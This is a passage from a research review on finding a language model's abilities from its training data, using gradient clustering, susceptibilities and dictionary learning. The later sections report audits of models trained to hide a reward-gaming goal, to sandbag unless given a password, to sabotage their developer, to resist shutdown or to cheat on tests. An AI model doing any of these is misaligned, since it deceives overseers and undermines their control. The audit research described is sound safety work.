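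They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and analysed 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction had two groups, noun phrases that rename something just mentioned and similar phrases in lists, and the loss on one group rose as the loss on the other fell. They based the labels on each token and the three before it, which favours short grammatical patterns. Such labels might miss an ability that depends on a whole paragraph, even if it is present in the groups.

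POLCA is hard to run on a large model because it needs frequent checkpoints and repeated calculations with the Hessian. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that directions that take less computation would probably work nearly as well.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) also used the timing of improvements, in a small model that learned to write numbers in English words. For each predicted word and each stretch of training, they estimated how much the overall parameter update reduced the loss on that word. The estimates form a table with stretches of training in place of queries. They split this table into 13 components, each with a list of the predictions it affects and a curve showing when the model learned it.

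Minniti and colleagues checked the components by using them to build a second, simpler model. Given the correct preceding words, it chose the same next word as the original 85% of the time. The components associated with zeros inside a number, as in 3002, were only weakly active, and the original model made most of its errors on such numbers. The researchers then trained another model with extra guidance from a program for naming numbers, and accuracy on these numbers rose from 62% to 89%. They have not tried the method on natural language or checked whether the same components appear in repeated runs.

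### Parts of the model in place of queries

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes each token by how the parts of the model respond to it. Its table has a row for every attention head and a column for every token, so it covers the whole text without requiring a query.

The entries are *susceptibilities*. *Patterning* (2026) defines a susceptibility as the rate at which some measured property of the model changes when the training data shift slightly towards a particular text. To estimate it without retraining, software samples many parameter settings close to the trained ones. For each setting $w$, it records the loss $\ell_{xy}(w)$ on token $y$ in context $x$, the average loss $L(w)$, and a quantity $\phi_C(w)$ tied to attention head $C$. The susceptibility is

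$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right]$$

The susceptibility is positive if the head's quantity tends to be high in settings that predict the token unusually well, and zero if the two are unrelated. Each token has a list of susceptibilities, one for each head.

Gordon and colleagues computed these lists for Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. They used 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of Pythia's training corpus, including computer code, court documents and medical papers. They linked each token to those with the most similar lists, and looked for groups with few links to the outside. They measured this by *conductance*, the total strength of a group's outward links divided by the total strength of all its members' links. If a tenth of that total strength leads outside, the group's conductance is 0.1. A random group has a conductance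 near 1, because nearly all its links lead outside.

The search starts from a random token, ranks the other tokens by how closely they are connected to it, and cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. It then sets those tokens aside and starts again. Early searches mostly hit the dense middle of the network, where no group is well separated, and the algorithm rejected what they found. Later searches found 510 groups.

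The groups depended on a token's role as well as its identity. An asterisk for multiplication was in a different group from an asterisk for italics, and an opening bracket in $f(x)$ was in a different group from one in a list of options. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject formed one group, and so did the letters h, u, y, o and w when used as variables after a multiplication sign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In most of 30 randomly sampled groups, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

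Some groups were related because they covered different parts of the same text. For example, web pages mark a link with an opening tag `<a>` and a closing tag `</a>`, and separate groups covered the opening bracket, the tag's name, its attributes and the name in the closing tag. To predict the name in the closing tag, a model has to remember which tag is open. A reader could recognise this as an ability, but only by combining several groups.

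As a check, Gordon and colleagues compared the groups with features from sparse autoencoders, which are directions in a model's activations. They counted a match if a feature was unusually active on a group's tokens and had low activity on other groups' tokens. Of the 510 groups, 259 (51%) had a match. Agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that those groups are real. The unmatched groups could also be real, because the features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and a token can activate several features but belong to only one group.

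### Do the groups survive in larger models?

Gordon and colleagues also recomputed the susceptibilities in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the conductance of the original 510 groups stayed well below 1 in every model. Larger models therefore respond similarly to the patterns that the small model had learned, but this test cannot detect patterns that only the larger models learned.

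When they searched the larger models directly, they found only 241 to 358 groups. A larger model has presumably learned more patterns, so the method is probably missing more of them. They suggest it may miss more because sampling is harder with more parameters, distances between longer lists are noisier, and responses to many patterns may blur together.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a later study, supports the first explanation. It examined sampling methods of this family in Pythia-1B. With the usual settings, the samples moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so they no longer described the trained model. Samples held closer to the trained model carried almost no information about the loss. Ji and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping every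 sample within a region where the predictions stay the same.

With this fix, Ji and colleagues tracked all 144 attention heads and MLP layers as the model learned to match brackets. For each component, they compared how sharply the predictions depended on its parameters with how much removing it changed the predictions. The two measures tended to change together between neighbouring checkpoints, with a median correlation of 0.51, but mostly because of a trend shared by the whole model. Measurements like these could eventually show when something new is forming inside a model, even without a test for it, but not what it is. Ji and colleagues had chosen bracket matching in advance because they knew how to check it.

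Susceptibilities have also been applied to a model with 9 billion parameters, but for a different purpose. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) studied a reward model, which scores replies for reinforcement learning. Reward models often give higher scores to long, heavily formatted replies, even when those replies are wrong. Wang and colleagues built a table with benchmark losses as rows and training examples as columns, specified how they wanted the losses to change, and solved for the weight each example should have. After retraining with those weights, accuracy rose from 42% to 57% on the questions where style favours the wrong reply, but fell from 88% to 74% where style favours the right one.

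Wang and colleagues call this reading the table "in reverse", since it goes from a desired behaviour to a choice of data. Every row is a behaviour that somebody decided to measure, so this is not reverse attribution in the sense used here. The experiment still shows how columns can be useful. The new weights made the model much worse at judging replies to harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training examples and confirmed it with a further experiment. But they noticed the side effect only because the benchmark included such requests.

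### Splitting fine-tuning gradients into components

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) comes closest to producing a list of abilities. Its method works on whole training examples, needs no queries, and applies to a chat model of a practical size. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,000 instruction-response pairs, using LoRA to train only 2.2 million added parameters.

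For each example, software computes the gradient and uses EK-FAC to find directions of high curvature. Rosser kept 50 directions for each of the 136 small matrices of trainable parameters, which reduces the gradient to 6,800 numbers. The software divides each number by the square root of the curvature in its direction. Taking the dot product of two such lists then amounts to dividing by the full curvature, as the influence formula does, so the result approximates the influence of one example on another. Finally, the software scales every list to the same vector length.

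The main step is *sparse dictionary learning*. It looks for a set of components, or *atoms*, $d_1$ to $d_K$, such that every example's list is close to a combination of a few of them:

$$\hat{g}_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_{ij} d_j$$

A penalty on the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ forces most of them to be zero. If an example asks for a numbered list of corrections to a text, its gradient might be 0.8 times a grammar atom plus 0.5 times a numbered-list atom. Ordinary clustering would have to put the example in either a grammar group or a numbered-list group.

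Rosser set the number of atoms to 500. To find out which were meaningful, he took the 20 examples with the largest coefficients for each atom and calculated the average cosine similarity between their original gradients. This average is the atom's *coherence*. Five atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 had a coherence above 0.1.

| Atom | Coherence | Examples that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 0.725 | 139 |
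| Grammar and sentence editing | 0.672 | 110 |
| Yes/no and true/false questions | 0.647 | 156 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.643 | 124 |
| Sorting items into categories | 0.614 | 176 |

Rosser considers most of the other 457 atoms to be noise or overly broad mixtures. Even a coherence of 0.1 is hard to interpret, because Rosser gives no average for examples picked at random. Two random lists of 2.2 million numbers would have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero, but the gradients of any two instruction examples may have something in common.

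The less coherent atoms included separate ones for bulleted and numbered lists, and several for computer code. Two atoms captured the habit of replying "Please provide the input" when an instruction refers to a missing text. The result also depends on the penalty. With a penalty ten times smaller, a typical atom was used by about 2,500 examples, half of the dataset, and every coefficient was zero when the penalty was ten times larger.

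The calculation takes little compute at this scale. Computing the gradients took under three minutes on eight A100 chips, and the remaining steps took about 25 minutes on ordinary processors, not counting the time to fit EK-FAC.

Related work has grouped gradients to improve training. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) groups fine-tuning examples into "latent skills", trains a specialised set of added parameters for each group, and trains a small router to choose between them. It reports better accuracy than other ways of grouping the data. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan, 2025) groups mathematical solutions by gradient to separate different strategies, so that a model making many attempts at a problem can try each strategy. This improved results by up to 10% on one dataset without any labels for the strategies.

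These gains show that the groups contain useful information, but not that each group corresponds to one ability, since training can benefit from a division that makes little sense to a reader. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) could check for such a match more directly, because they built toy models whose parts they knew. Their method, which also splits gradients into a few shared directions, recovered those parts almost perfectly. They then applied it to a real language model, but had no known answer to compare those results with.

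### What steering confirms

Because an atom is a direction in the parameters, Rosser could steer the model by adding the atom to its weights or subtracting it, instead of changing its activations. He tested five atoms with 100 questions each, about 60 that invited the behaviour and about 40 that were neutral, and used a simple text search to detect the behaviour. He tried five strengths in both directions, and the table shows the most extreme results.

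| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with yes, no, true or false | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Writing a block of code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists from 33% to 94% is strong evidence that the atom controls this behaviour, because damage to the model could hardly produce it. The falls are less convincing, because a badly damaged model would also stop writing lists or answering yes and no. Rosser reports that the yes/no atom made the model incoherent at high strengths, and that the model without the missing-input habit simply replied "Okay." A comparison with random directions of the same size would help rule out damage, but he does not report one.

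Steering also shows that coherence scores are poor predictors of which atoms affect the model's behavior. The bulleted-list atom had the largest effect and one of the lowest coherence scores, so some of the atoms that look like noise may also control a behavior.

A successful steering test doesn't show where the behaviour came from. Gemma was already a chat model before this fine-tuning and could surely write bulleted lists. The 143 examples that use the atom may have strengthened the habit, weakened it or left it unchanged. To find out, one would have to fine-tune the model again without those examples and count the lists it writes. In the experiments on abstention and refusal, deleting the highest-scoring examples often changed very little, which is a reason for caution about assuming that these 143 had an effect.

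Steering also does not distinguish a habit from an ability. If 94 of the 100 replies contained bulleted lists, then most replies to the neutral questions contained them too, although those questions did not call for lists. The model had become more inclined to write lists, but no better at writing them. For most of the behaviours tested, only inclination can be measured. Arithmetic would have been more informative, because one can count correct answers, but Rosser did not steer the arithmetic atom.

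### Token patterns, formats, tasks or abilities?

The four main methods differ in what they group and in what they use instead of queries, and this largely determines what they find.

| Method | Parameters | What it groups | In place of queries | Typical group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta Discovery from Gradients | 19 million | Tokens | Other tokens | One token, predicted for one reason |
| POLCA | 9 and 40 million | Tokens | Moments in training | A grammatical construction |
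| Susceptibility clusters | 14 million, with checks up to 1.4 billion | Tokens | Attention heads | A token in a particular role |
| Gradient Atoms | 4 billion | Fine-tuning examples | Directions shared by many examples | A type of task or a format |

Only a few of the token groups are clearly abilities, such as continuing a number sequence or carrying a 1. Most are narrower. A single token's gradient reflects whatever helped to predict that token, so the parts of a longer task end up in different groups. In a worked sum, the digits, operators and line breaks could each belong to a separate group.

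The gradient of a whole example captures the task as a whole but mixes it with the format of the answer. Rosser finds that atoms correspond to types of task rather than topics, and sees this as support for the idea that models learn procedures. Format could explain much of this pattern, because Kim and colleagues found that gradients reflect the form of an answer more than its content. The five most coherent atoms all involve short or formulaic answers. But simple arithmetic and short factual questions have separate atoms even though some of the factual answers are also numbers, so format is not the whole explanation. One could test how much format matters by rewriting the arithmetic answers as full sentences and checking whether the examples still share an atom.

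Some of these methods also don't trace abilities back to the training data. POLCA's addition experiment grouped held-out problems, which shows what the model learned together but not which documents it learned from. Ordinary attribution could find those documents by using the group as its query. For example, the query could be the average log-probability of all the digits that require carrying, and influence scores could then rank the training documents by their effect on that average.

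So far, these methods have recovered abilities the researchers already knew about. Rosser describes the fine-tuning data as a mixture that includes arithmetic, grammar correction, classification and code, and the clearest atoms match that description. Testing a new method on known abilities is sensible because researchers can check the results. The habit of asking for missing input is a better example of what reverse attribution is for. Few people would think to test for it, yet it appeared in two atoms, and a person could identify it by reading the examples behind them.

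## Would a list of abilities made this way be complete?

A list made this way would almost certainly be incomplete. A complete list would have an entry for every ability the model acquired in training, including those nobody has thought to test. Even much better methods than today's would probably leave gaps, though some look easier to close than others.

### Abilities made of separate parts

If a model combines things it learned from different documents, reverse attribution may find no group of documents for the combination. Lee and colleagues' models could add and then multiply, although no training document used that order. Grouping the documents could therefore have revealed only addition and multiplication as separate abilities.

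Combinations also quickly outnumber the parts. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out that the number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps. Rosser found 43 atoms with coherence above 0.1. If each could serve as any step of a task, there would be 1,849 possible two-step tasks and 79,507 three-step tasks.

A list of parts would still narrow the search. Most of the 1,849 pairs would make no sense, and a program could write test problems for the rest. But testers would like to know which combinations to expect, and experiments disagree about whether a model that has the parts can combine them:

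- *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that learned pairs of mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning. They often scored above 69% on each skill, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both.
- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model did learn to combine programming skills, having solved almost none of the combined problems before reinforcement learning. It suggests that code is easier to combine because one can merge existing modules without inventing a new strategy.
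- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems, but only if its earlier fine-tuning data had included chains of two. Without them, the model did not improve, although it could solve the individual problems.
- *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-step combinations raised accuracy on three-step ones from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

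The last two results suggest that chaining steps is partly an ability of its own, with its own training examples. Reverse attribution might therefore find it as a separate group. A list that included both chaining and the individual operations would be a fairly good guide to what to test, but it would not replace testing.

### Rare documents

A sample may leave out the documents behind an ability altogether. Rosser acknowledges that his 5,000 examples may not cover rare behaviours. Suppose that an ability comes from a class of documents that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the training data. The chance that 5,000 random documents include at least one of them is

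$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{5000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.05} \approx 5\%$$

Such a class is rare only in relative terms. A corpus of 5 trillion tokens contains about 10 billion documents of 512 tokens, so the class would have nearly 100,000 documents, which may be plenty for a model to learn from.

A sample of 300,000 documents would have a 95% chance of including at least one member, but a group needs more than one document. Rosser judged each atom by 20 examples. A 95% chance of including 20 members would require a sample of about 2.8 million documents. At the speed he reported, computing their gradients would take roughly a day on the same eight chips. That is practical for a small model, but a class ten times as rare would need ten times as many documents.

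Targeted sampling can do better. Suppose a filter that takes little compute selects 1% of the corpus, and this 1% contains 90% of the class. A random 5,000 documents from the selection would then include 4.5 members on average, with about a 1% chance of including none. But someone has to choose the filter, so a chemistry filter, for example, will help find abilities in chemistry only if someone thinks to look for them.

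One can avoid choosing a subject by sorting the corpus into, say, 1,000 topics and taking five documents from each. If half the documents in a small topic belong to the rare class, the chance of including at least one of them is 97%. Gordon and colleagues did something similar by sampling each part of their corpus equally. But this doesn't help with a class scattered thinly across large topics. Text that shows how to do something may well be scattered this way, since people explain similar methods in many subjects.

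### Groups that are hard to name

Even if a method finds the right documents, what the model learned from them can be hard to tell from their content. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset of business skills that turned out to make Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

To study such cases, they built an automated search for fine-tuning data that look ordinary but cause an unexpected behaviour. The search produced 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 examples, for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and writing as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

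Ye and colleagues then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to each read examples from eight datasets and choose the resulting behaviour from a list. The table compares their answers with those of a leading language model.

| What counted as correct | Guessing | Researchers | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed behaviour that the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour the search had aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

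The rate for guessing is high in the first row because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. The row also overstates how well the language model did, because when the model missed the intended behaviour it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused.

Naming a group found by reverse attribution would be harder in one respect, because there would be no list of eight answers to choose from. When a language model had to suggest four side effects without a list, all four failed to match the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets. But the search had favoured datasets with surprising effects, so ordinary groups should be easier to name.

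One can train a copy of the model on the group of documents and look for changes, instead of relying on the documents' content. Another option is to describe the group's effect in words. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search for the standing instruction that makes the original model fit a dataset best. A second model reads that instruction and predicts five ways training on the data would change behaviour. This seems best suited to tendencies such as flattery. An instruction can lead a model to flatter, but it is unlikely to make the model good at arithmetic, so the description could miss a new ability.

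### Abilities learned from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data, so the corpus from earlier training may not contain the sources of what it learns. How much this matters depends on whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or mainly strengthens existing ones. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes this question as unsettled. In one study it cites, reinforcement learning often helped models solve a problem within a few attempts, but the original model did better when many attempts were allowed. Other studies found that models learned new combinations of existing skills.

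If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens existing abilities, a list based on pretraining would include most of the model's abilities. It would still be a poor guide to what the model can do reliably. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is very different in practice from one that solves it nine times out of ten.

A developer can also save the model's outputs and their rewards and analyse them as training data. This is difficult because each output affects the model in two ways. It changes the parameters directly, and the changed model then writes different outputs, which become the next training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals that would be the same for a fixed corpus. *Replay* leaves an output out of training but keeps the later outputs as they were, while *intervention* leaves it out and lets the altered model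 write new ones.

Suppose a rewarded solution in the first round makes a model slightly more likely to check its work, so that 12 of its next 100 solutions include a check instead of 10. Replay would leave out the first solution but still train on all 12 checked ones, two of which exist only because of it. Intervention would also remove the effect of those two. Rege gives an example in which the effects measured by replay and intervention have opposite signs, and proves that complete knowledge of every possible replay is not, in general, enough to calculate the effect of intervention. It is enough in some cases where the model affects later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known.

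*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by scoring only the data from a single round of training, using the dot product of gradients. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows the data's effect through later rounds, with an extra term for changes in the later data. For two simulated robots, its linear datamodeling scores were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for gradient dot products. Leaving out the extra term made almost no difference, but the test covered only two rounds, so changes in the data had little time to build up.

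Such scores can be useful even if they are not very accurate. When Liu and colleagues used them to discard harmful training examples, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model became less toxic more than three times as fast. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) and *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) also use approximate influence to select data for reinforcement learning.

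Finding the source of a particular behaviour is a harder test. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter model first learned from ten examples to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, some outputs containing "QZXBT" received a bonus. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the bonus outputs reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random outputs had no effect.

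Attribution scores picked out bonus outputs at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the behaviour, worked about as well. The attribution scores were also the same for every output in a step, so they couldn't show which outputs had mattered. When Nautiyal scored individual outputs and corrected for how predictable they were, the results changed from one training run to the next, and even when the same model generated a fresh set of outputs. The gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens alone were more consistent, so it may be better to group short passages than whole outputs.

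### Abilities that need the right prompt or tool

Some abilities appear only under certain conditions. A model might solve a problem when asked to work step by step but fail when asked for the answer alone. Reverse attribution has an advantage here because it starts from documents, so it can point to a possible ability before the model has shown it. Confirming that the model has the ability still requires a test that brings it out.

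Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that others had trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting did not reliably reveal what the models could do, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration brought out their full performance. The demonstration had to come from the same test, so the testers needed to know which ability to look for. Fine-tuning this way also improved some models that had not been trained to do badly, so it is hard to tell whether a demonstration has revealed an ability or taught one.

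Tools are a harder problem for any list based on training data. A model that writes good search queries can answer questions about today's news if a developer connects it to a search engine. The training data might explain the queries, but the answers also depend on the search engine. A list could include writing search queries, and testers could then consider what the model could do with new tools.

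### Measuring completeness

Researchers could measure how complete a list is by planting known abilities in the training data. They would add documents that teach, say, 20 unusual abilities, train one model with those documents and one without, and confirm that only the first has the abilities. They would then give that model and its training data to a team that doesn't know what the 20 abilities are, and count how many appear on the team's list.

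If the team found 14 of the 20 planted abilities, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. The team should also analyse data with nothing planted, since a list of 10,000 guesses might include all 20 abilities by luck. It should also plant rare abilities, unseen combinations and abilities learned from rewards, to find out which of these gaps matter most.

The experiments on reverse attribution were not blind in this way, but comparing two methods can give a rough estimate of completeness without planting anything. If the methods find patterns independently, the share of one method's patterns that the other also finds estimates how complete the other method is. Gordon and colleagues matched about half of their groups with features from sparse autoencoders, which would suggest that the autoencoders found about half of all the patterns. But the same patterns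 are probably easy for both methods to find, which biases the estimate upward, and the features came from a different model, which probably biases it downward.

### Blind audits

The nearest evidence from blind searches comes from audits, in which investigators look for something others trained into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of gaming its rewards and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Marks and colleagues also introduced new techniques, including having the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things it hides when writing as an assistant.

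Later audits covered more behaviours or used automated investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated agent examined models together. Some of these models tried to sabotage Anthropic but had not been trained to hide it.

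Sheshadri and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Audit | What investigators looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One hidden objective | Three of four teams found it |
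| Anthropic | Ten behaviours | The agent found seven |
| Taylor and colleagues | Hidden abilities in two of five models | One model classified correctly, then two when the team could train the models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage in three of five models | All five classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One behaviour in each of 56 models | Success in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool |

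How a behaviour was planted made a large difference to how often tools found it. Some of Sheshadri and colleagues' models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the best tool found it in over 80% of runs. Others learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing, and for those the average success rate across tools was 22%. A measure of completeness based on planted abilities would probably also depend on how they were planted.

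Investigators also failed to interpret good evidence. In a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool identified internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. But the investigating agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Someone reading a group of training documents could make the same mistake.

### Hidden behaviours and unknown abilities

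Investigators must find hidden behaviours, like unknown abilities, without a test for them. But unknown abilities are harder to find in one respect. Most of the planted behaviours are tendencies, and some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while an ability to solve a certain kind of equation may not appear until someone asks for it.

In another respect, untested abilities should be easier to find, because many of the audited models were trained to conceal their behaviour. An ability that nobody has tested is usually not hidden, and the model will probably use it when a task calls for it.

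Taylor and colleagues' exercise comes closest to a search for abilities, but the investigators had a fixed set of tests and only had to decide which models were underperforming on which tests. Someone looking for unknown abilities has no such set, and does not know how many abilities there are or when to stop looking.

Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of the model. Abilities from pretraining may be spread more widely. A more realistic test would therefore plant abilities in the pretraining data, using as few documents for each as a natural ability might have behind it. That would require a full pretraining run, but a single run could include many planted abilities.
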